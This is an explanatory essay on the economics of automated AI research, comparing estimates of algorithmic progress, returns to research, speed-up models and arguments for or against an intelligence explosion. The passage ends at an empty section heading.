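# The economics of automated AI research: steady speed-up or intelligence explosion

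## What AI progress is made of and what automating research means

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. The work is done by agents, which are language models that write and run code, read the output and carry on, sometimes for hours, without a person directing each step. AI companies now use large numbers of agents in their own research. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

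In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sixty years later, experts disagree about whether this has begun. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of people from AI companies, government and universities. Some saw today's agents as the early stages of the process Good described, while others saw them as an improvement in tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Much of this disagreement is economic, because it concerns which inputs produce AI progress and how much more progress results when one of them becomes cheap.

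### Where a better model comes from

A language model learns first by predicting enormous amounts of text (pre-training) and then by practising tasks and receiving feedback (post-training). Developers can improve the next model in three ways. They can use more training compute, the computation that goes into training a model for use or release. For notable models, this has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They can find better algorithms, such as the transformer, which replaced an older kind of neural network called the LSTM. They can also improve the data by filtering web text, having other models write training examples, or building practice environments that automatically score a model's attempts.

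Researchers usually combine the second and third of these into one number, algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's result now takes a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is called algorithmic progress, even when the gain came from data. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. If a company uses four times the compute and methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold, and its new model should perform about as well as one trained with twelve times the compute and the old methods.

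Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the improvement that compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity growth from output that labour and capital don't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) produced the estimate that much later work starts from. The study used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, recording each model's size, how much text it was trained on and how well it predicted passages from standard collections. It then fitted an equation for how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow, letting a model's "effective" size and data rise with its publication date. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency rose a little under threefold a year. Growth in compute contributed even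 more to progress over the period. The study did not cover post-training.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose different sizes use nearly the same algorithms, 1% more training compute went with a horizon about 0.45% longer. At that ratio, effective compute must have grown nearly fourteenfold a year to double the horizon every seven months. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, algorithms must account for the remaining growth of roughly 3.5-fold, which is the paper's own estimate. This estimate includes post-training, but its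 interval is very wide, from about twofold to 37-fold, and the ratio between compute and horizon is based on only two model families.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence again for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho's best guess for all of training was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

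The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and gets only about 1.6-fold a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. This method includes gains from imitation as well as invention, since a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, and the large model's compute is then left out of the total. It can also base a trend on very few models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken as a trend, that fivefold gain in a month would be more than 200-millionfold in a year.

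Data probably explains a good deal of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ enough to explain that gain, as Ho points out, but the text they learned from does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also found that some of the measured gain appears only in large training runs. The evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than "several-fold a year".

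### One turn of the research cycle

Those efficiency gains come from many small investigations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six steps and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end). OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' output by the same six steps, so we can follow an investigation through them and see where the agents are used.

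When a team suspects that its model would reason better if it trained on more mathematics, someone has to decide whether to commit people and chips to testing the idea. Humans still make that decision. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, and the company says that people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Next the team designs a test, choosing the model sizes, the comparison and the result that would settle the question. Agents have begun to do this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety. The agents devised every experiment themselves, though people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule.

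The third step is building the code and the dataset, which is where agents do the most. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At OpenAI, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent work in January.

Then the experiment has to run, often across many machines, and someone or something has to watch for crashes. OpenAI recorded a marked rise in the use of AI agents for this work between January and August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, which show that the agents' performance was uneven. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

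When the results come back, the team must work out whether the mathematics helped or a bug in the comparison made it look that way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents already draw the charts and search for patterns across runs. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at knowing which results to trust.

Finally, the team communicates its findings so that others can act on them. Agents have made some of this communication unnecessary. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

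So the middle of the cycle is more automated than the steps where somebody has to choose. Even in the middle, people often step in. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in the November count, and over half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. The overall pattern is easier to trust than any single percentage, because OpenAI is reporting on its own product and, for the July figures, an AI classifier judged which sessions had succeeded.

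### How effort turns into progress

Suppose the agents double the amount of research a company gets done. How much faster does efficiency grow? Economists have a standard equation for questions of this kind. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

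new ideas = (research effort)^λ × (existing efficiency)^(1−β)

"New ideas" means how much algorithmic efficiency is rising at a given moment. Research effort combines three inputs: human researchers, experimental compute for trial runs that test ideas, and the inference compute that agents run on. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of the three, weighting each by its share of spending, though these shares are poorly known. They cite one estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used the rest. There is no public figure for spending on agents, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

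The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much discoveries increase when more research effort is applied at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles discoveries if λ = 1, but multiplies them by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed effort would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, each percentage gain takes more work than the last. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and some improvements have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Outside AI, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that industries from agriculture to semiconductors had needed more and more research to keep growing at a stable rate.

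What matters most in the end is the ratio of the two exponents. Dividing the equation by existing efficiency turns it into a percentage growth rate:

growth of efficiency = (research effort)^λ ÷ (existing efficiency)^β

When progress is steady this rate stays constant, so the top and the bottom of the fraction must be growing equally fast. That means λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of efficiency, or

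r = λ/β = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of effort

This r is the returns to research, meaning the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of effort eventually yields. It can be estimated without measuring λ or β separately, by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. If effort and efficiency both triple each year, r is 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year with the same growth in effort, r would be about 2.1, so the wide uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes r uncertain too. This method also works only while progress is steady, and successful automation might change that.

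### Four things that go by one name

People in this debate use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Others use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues note would include almost every technology in history. It is more useful to ask which of four things is happening.

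The weakest form of automated research is task automation, in which an agent takes over a step that a person used to do. This need not change the pace of research. If an agent writes in ten minutes the code that used to take a day, but the experiment then waits a week for chips, the cycle is only a day shorter.

A constant speed-up, in which AI progress runs at, say, twice its former pace and stays there, is a stronger claim. Suppose λ and β in the equation are both 0.5, so that r is 1, and effort and efficiency each triple every year. If agents then double research effort once, overnight, efficiency growth jumps from threefold a year to about 4.7-fold. It gradually falls back to threefold because the easy ideas run out sooner, leaving efficiency twice as high as it would otherwise have been. That lead is worth about seven and a half months of progress at the old pace. Economists call this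 a level effect. A rate effect, a lasting rise in growth, requires effort to grow faster. To hold progress at double the pace, effort would have to rise ninefold every year instead of threefold, so agents would have to keep adding more effort each year, through better models or greater numbers.

In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up although human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and effective effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency then replaces effort in the growth equation, and the growth rate becomes efficiency^(λ−β). Each gain makes the next come faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1, so progress can fade even when AI does all the research. Full automation in this case produces an acceleration only if r is above 1, a condition missing from Good's argument.

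An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to compress many years of AI progress into one year or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. In the simple case with fixed exponents, any r above 1 eventually leads to that result, which is a good reason to doubt that the exponents stay fixed. An acceleration can also start and then run out. For example, a training process might have two necessary parts that each use half the compute, only one of which AI can improve. Reducing that part's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and the acceleration would then stop.

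Agents are already automating research tasks, but that doesn't guarantee that the loop will sustain itself. If it never does, and agents take over more and more of the work of building and running experiments while people still choose what to try, the result is at most a speed-up. How much faster would AI progress become, and how long would the gain last?

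## The view that steady automated experimentation is what changes the pace

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that agents can make AI progress much faster without good research judgement, because most research needs little of it. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at this kind of work. Favaro and Clark cite Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argue that AI is taking over the perspiration. If so, a company's pace depends mostly on how many experiments it can run and how soon it gets the results.

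Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had made the case at greater length a month earlier in *Automating AI Research* (2026), which describes most of the field's work as "meat and potatoes" engineering. Software can even decide which settings to vary from one experiment to the next. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, and concedes that without them it would advance itself more slowly. The claim is therefore that uncreative agents would still speed up research, and the disagreement is over how much.

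### Many tries, small gains

A small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026 illustrates steady automated experimentation. As VentureBeat describes it, an agent receives about five minutes on a chip and a script that trains a small language model. It forms a hypothesis, edits the code, trains the model and measures how well it predicts unseen text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

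The experiments ran for 48 hours without a break, which is longer than a normal working week. Fewer than 3% of them worked, a rate that would discourage most people, but nobody had to sit through the 680 failures.

Anthropic's agents showed the same advantage on the AI safety problem the company gave them in April. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its supervisor, and the score was the share of the performance lost to weak supervision that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. That is about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week, so the extra time may explain part of the difference. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

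In both cases people had given the agents a single number to improve. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, doubts that this kind of success extends very far. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that agents will automate engineering and basic model research, but argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together, which means watching many measures at once.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, considers how much routine research could yield. It describes a hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them improving current methods and 200 looking for new ones. Ball starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a leading company's efficiency rises about fourfold a year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would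 produce a fortyfold annual gain, which Ball thinks unlikely because people may already have found most of the practical improvements. Agents might instead double the annual gain to eightfold, or raise it by only a fifth, to 4.8-fold.

These outcomes are closer together than they look. Efficiency compounds, so the pace of progress is the number of doublings per year. Fourfold growth is two doublings. Compared with that pace, 4.8-fold growth is only 13% faster, and eightfold growth, at three doublings, is only 1.5 times as fast. Fortyfold growth is about 5.3 doublings, or 2.7 times as fast.

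### When people still choose the direction

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, perhaps because good judgement doesn't come from more training or because chips and electricity run short, while today's models keep spreading through the economy. Anthropic considers this unlikely. In the most dramatic future, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends on how much compute they have. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to the middle scenario, in which agents do most of the work of AI development and efficiency gains keep compounding, but humans still set research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000.

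The people who remain also limit how fast the company can go. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that hasn't sped up caps the speed of the whole. If people still do 5% of the work and agents do the other 95% instantly, output can rise at most twentyfold. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, the human part has to fall to 1% or less, and to do the work of 100,000, it has to fall to 0.1% or less. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which may not be nearly small enough.

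Human code review already became a bottleneck at the company once agents were writing most of the code, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Lambert expects supervising agents to become a bottleneck too. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some people still gain from 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day.

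The human part is shrinking, though. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development work that agents completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Most of the work still needed closer human involvement, but the share is changing too fast for any fixed limit to be a good forecast.

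### What slower researchers would cost

Faster and more numerous researchers help only if research labour matters a great deal to progress. No company has ever had fifty times as many researchers as its rivals, so in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland ask instead what a company would lose if it had far less labour. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 AI chip running for a year.

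| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent one calendar year in which agents work fifty times as fast as people. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much labour slows progress tenfold, then gaining even more should speed it up at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress 20 times as fast. Chan and colleagues argue similarly, but more briefly, that progress would probably slow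 dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today or if they worked a tenth as fast.

Greenblatt acknowledges that the argument also works in reverse, so anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp. But even a strong intuition that SlowCorp would do badly doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would do much better, because losing labour could be disastrous even if adding it would hardly help. Greenblatt gives the example of wheat, which needs both land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water wouldn't produce a hundred times as much wheat. Similarly, if research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, and companies had already hired enough people to keep their chips usefully busy, SlowCorp would be severely slowed while AutomatedCorp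 would be no faster than NormalCorp.

Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, so research can't depend on a narrow ratio of people to chips. Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans and have weaker researchers. To them, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. Unless there is reason to think extra labour stops helping at exactly the human level, the best guess is that the jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is similar to the jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. The numbers already include a heavy discount for crowding. The first jump multiplies the staff by five, which counts as about 3.1 times the useful labour, and the second multiplies it by fifty, which counts as only 3.2 times.

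One reader's objection under the post is harder to answer. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but no methods designed for that ratio, and its week is too short even for a normal training run. A company that had always worked under these constraints would have learned to train models in a day and automate its routine comparisons. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower. Part of the imagined loss therefore comes from the sudden change, and that part is no reason to expect a matching gain at AutomatedCorp.

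Even if the factor of 20 is right, it doesn't apply to Anthropic's middle scenario. AutomatedCorp's agents are as good as the world's 100 best researchers, so they have plenty of judgement, whereas the perspiration argument requires only agents that are fast, numerous and tireless. Greenblatt attributes a factor of three in the fiftyfold speed to round-the-clock work, so tirelessness is a small part of AutomatedCorp's advantage.

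### What never stopping is worth

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person working a standard 40-hour week. If a company replaced its researchers with the same number of agents, no better or faster than the people but always at work, its research labour would rise 4.2-fold.

Its research effort would rise by less, because the company has no more chips to run experiments on. If labour and compute count equally, labour enters the sum for effort with an exponent of one half, and effort rises by the square root of 4.2, or about 2.05 times. With returns to research of r = 1, efficiency eventually ends up 2.05 times as high as it would have been. If efficiency was tripling every year, the company has gained

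ln 2.05 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.65 years,

or about eight months of progress. This is a level effect, so efficiency then goes back to tripling every year.

The company also builds its eight-month lead gradually. With λ and β both at 0.5, as in the earlier example, it gains half of the lead in the first 13 months but takes almost four years to gain nine-tenths. An observer in the first year could easily mistake the early gains for a permanent change of pace.

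In the middle scenario, if people keep 5% of the work and agents do the rest instantly, labour rises twentyfold and effort about 4.5-fold, a gain of about 16 months of progress. That is a bigger lead, but it's still a level effect. Favaro and Clark describe even their conservative reading, in which Claude never develops good research judgement, as "compounding acceleration". Handing a fixed share of the work to agents doesn't produce that. For acceleration to compound, the human share has to keep shrinking, or each human decision has to direct more and better work every year. Lambert similarly describes better infrastructure as a fixed improvement in the rate of experimentation.

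### What a growing workforce is worth

A rate effect requires faster growth in research effort, and agents make this possible because a company can copy them. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple equation for it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the amount of AI labour as

L = C × A

where C is the compute devoted to research and A is the efficiency with which agents use it. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many agents. If the agents then need half the compute for the same work, it can double their number again.

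Extra chips alone make less difference than one might expect, because human workforces have been growing quickly too. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of AI agents grew only as fast as the stock of chips, it would grow only modestly faster than staff did in those years. But hiring can't continue at that rate for long. A company with 5,000 staff that tripled its workforce every year would employ more than a million people after five years.

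Improving efficiency matters more. Suppose human labour and compute both triple every year and count equally towards research effort, and that r is 1. Effort then triples every year, and so does efficiency. If agents do all the research instead, their labour grows with both compute and efficiency, so it rises 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. Effort rises by the square root of 9 × 3, about 5.2-fold, and so does efficiency. But this faster efficiency growth makes the agents' labour grow more than ninefold, which raises efficiency growth again. The process settles when efficiency grows ninefold a year, because labour then grows 27-fold, compute grows threefold, and effort grows by the square root of 27 × 3, which is 9.

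Efficiency now triples twice a year instead of once, so software progress remains at double its old pace. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Only half of each gain feeds back into further gains, so the loop amplifies the progress driven by growing compute but can't sustain it alone. If compute stopped growing, progress would gradually slow. Ord points out that this kind of equation includes only cheaper labour, not more intelligent labour, so it probably understates what agents could do.

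### Forethought's speed-up calculator

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, turned this reasoning into a calculator in 2026. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, asks how much faster software progress would be if agents did all AI research but no intelligence explosion followed. The calculator has five inputs:

- gL is the growth rate of the human research workforce today.
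- gC is the growth rate of compute, which Davidson assumes stays the same after automation.
- γ (gamma) describes how strongly growth in compute turns into growth in the work of automated researchers. That work grows at γ × gC, so with γ = 1 it grows as fast as compute, and with a higher γ it grows faster because more training also makes each researcher more productive.
- α (alpha) is labour's share of research effort, with compute for experiments making up the rest.
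- r_cog is the part of the returns to research that runs through thinking alone. It is the number of further doublings of software efficiency that result when one doubling makes the agents' labour twice as plentiful.

The speed-up has two parts, multiplied together. One is the faster growth of research inputs:

(α × γ × gC + (1 − α) × gC) ÷ (α × gL + (1 − α) × gC)

The top is the growth of effort with automated researchers, before any feedback, and the bottom is the growth of effort with human ones.

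The other part is the feedback factor, 1/(1 − r_cog). With r_cog at 0.6, a doubling of software efficiency leads to another 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, then 0.216, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 doublings for every one that the outside inputs produce. In the tripling example above, the factor was 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would run 3.3 times as fast as it does today. Total progress would speed up less, because about half of it comes from growth in training compute, which doesn't accelerate. That gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1 times the current pace. At that rate, a decade's progress would take a little under five years.

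A simple set of inputs gives the same answer. Suppose the human workforce doubles every year and compute quadruples, which is two doublings, with α at 0.5, γ at 1 and r_cog at 0.6. The growth of effort then rises from 1.5 doublings a year to 2, a factor of 1.33, and the feedback loop multiplies that factor by 2.5, for a total speed-up of 3.3. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from the feedback loop, and the faster-growing workforce adds only a third more.

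The result is very sensitive to r_cog. If we lower it to 0.4, software progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.2, and if we raise it to 0.8, the factor is 6.7. Total progress would then run at 1.6 or 3.8 times today's pace. We can't reliably distinguish between these values with existing data.

The growth of compute matters just as much. Suppose r_cog is 0.6 again, but compute only doubles each year once agents have taken over, because money, chips or electricity run short. Software progress is then 1.7 times as fast as today, instead of 3.3 times. Training compute also grows at half its former rate, so total progress is only about 1.1 times as fast as today. Full automation would then do little more than make up for the slower growth in compute. The steady view thus depends on the data-centre boom continuing, even though its advocates talk mostly about agents.

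The feedback factor is 10 when r_cog is 0.9 and becomes infinite when r_cog reaches 1, where the calculator stops working. A small increase in r_cog can therefore turn a steady speed-up into something much more dramatic, and we may be close to that point. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

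## The view that a self-reinforcing loop will matter far more

People who expect an intelligence explosion think the feedback from AI to AI research will pass the point where Davidson's calculator stops working. Progress would then keep accelerating even if a company added no new chips. If the pace of progress only doubled and then held steady, each year would bring two years of progress at the old pace, whereas an explosion could bring five or ten.

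### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord points out that the argument relies on repetition, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

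Repeated improvement isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose the second machine is 20% better than the first, the third is 10% better than the second, the fourth is 5% better than the third, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better successor, as Good said, but none is 50% better than the first. Good gave a reason to expect improvements to continue, but not to stay large or come quickly.

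Feedback loops are also common in technology. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. That loop has run for decades without an explosion.

Even when AI does all the research, the remaining ideas still get harder to find. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI to get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

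### The repaired argument

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, turns this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They imagine AI that can do every task in AI software research, running on a fixed number of chips. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more automated researchers, and more capable software lets each one do better work.

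This workforce could be very large from the start, because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises as developers scale up their models. With 100 times the training compute, they usually make the model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much text. Each copy then takes ten times as much computing power to run, but the company has 100 times as much, so it can run ten times as many copies.

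A copy might do much less than a human researcher. If an agent has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million agents do the work of only a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months, so agents would soon need less computation to match an expert. They roughly guessed that the extra researchers would shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

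After that jump, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of software after automation takes 60 days, each doubling of software doubles the research workforce, and nothing else limits research. If r is 1.2, doubling all the research done so far yields 1.2 doublings of software. One doubling of software then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers, it takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long, so the second doubling takes about 53 days. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.8), or 2.38, times as much work as the last and 1.19 times as long, so the second takes about 71 days.

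| Doubling of software | Workforce | Work needed if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1.2 | Work needed if r = 0.8 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 60 days | 1 | 60 days |
| Second | 2 | 1.78 | 53 days | 2.38 | 71 days |
| Third | 4 | 3.17 | 48 days | 5.66 | 85 days |

The two paths separate slowly, but the gap becomes large. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take just over a year if r is 1.2 and about four years if r is 0.8. With r at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes three weeks. With r at 0.8, the eighth already takes more than six months, which is slower than before automation.

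The initial jump also matters a great deal. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take five years at the old pace of one every six months. At a constant 60 days each they would take 20 months, and the acceleration from r = 1.2 would shorten this to about 12. So when r is only slightly above 1, the jump saves more time than the loop over the first thousandfold improvement, and the loop becomes more important later.

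Human population growth is a precedent for this kind of acceleration. In a 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues point out that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million. The next doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population had more farmers and more people who could invent better ways to farm, and the extra food supported further growth. That acceleration has since ended, and Davidson and colleagues expect any accelerating process to slow down eventually.

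Software must have limits too, because no algorithm can get unlimited ability out of a fixed number of chips. But Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above human level. Humans were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and probably not the cleverest possible. They also argue that if AI can do all the research sooner, more of the easy improvements will be left for it to find, so r is more likely to be above 1 at that point.

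### How large the explosion might be

Knowing that r is above 1 isn't enough to tell how far progress would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates, when both software and training compute were improving, so software alone would have to produce as much progress as the two did together.

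Their answer depends on how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, on r, and on how far software is from its limits. In their model, r falls as software approaches those limits, so the explosion eventually ends. No one has measured any of these three quantities well, so the percentages are best read as two informed people's guesses. They still think a fairly small explosion is much more likely than a huge one.

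A small explosion could still change the competition between companies. Ord argues that faster progress would widen the gap in ability between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. If the leader progressed at ten times the old pace, a rival three months behind would trail by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Eth and Davidson add that many proposals for regulating AI rely on keeping track of chips, which would reveal little if the progress came from software.

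### Loops that include chips and money

Holding chips fixed simplifies the argument, but a real company would keep buying them, and AI could help design and manufacture them. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustaining acceleration at about 50% for the software loop alone, about 65% for AI-designed chips, and about 80% for chip production by AI and robots. If the loops work together, their returns add up, and the chance rises to about 75% for software and chip design, and 90% for all three.

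*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a model of the whole economy. In the model, research progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software could help engineers design faster chips, which could run more automated researchers. The model also includes a second, economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

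This means the software loop doesn't have to sustain itself. Suppose a doubling of software leads directly to only 0.8 of another doubling, so the software loop alone would fade. If better chips and extra revenue add another 0.3, the total is 1.1, and each round of improvement is larger than the last.

The paper simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Using recent trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity, a point at which modeled growth becomes infinite, within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this as long as automation spreads fast enough.

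This result is striking because it involves so little automation outside software. But the scenario requires full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. The wider loops also depend on factories, power stations and customers, which can't grow as quickly as software can improve. The claim that an acceleration will take six years is also much weaker than the claim that a decade of progress will be compressed into one.

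### Why the curve need not reach infinity

Nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable, so a singularity in a model mainly means that the model will stop being accurate before that point. Ord argues that even the growth toward infinity comes partly from the choice of equation. The usual growth equations treat feedback as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. But developers have to design, train and test a new system before they can use it for research. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

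In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple example in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, which produces a singularity. But if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and there is no singularity. Ord shows that this holds however much each round improves the system.

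An intelligence explosion, in the sense of many years of progress in one year, doesn't require a singularity. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve the software by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. After a year the software is 32,768 times as good, which is 15 doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take seven and a half years.

How quickly this could happen depends on how much companies can shorten each generation, since a large training run can take months. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to save time. If a two-month training run becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish it in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the system better. Ord doubts that this could continue indefinitely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development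 cycle limits the loop once research is moving quickly, and that rising difficulty can later end the acceleration. But if companies share or copy each other's improvements, the loop can sustain itself across the industry even when it's too weak within any one company.

### Why more researchers aren't enough

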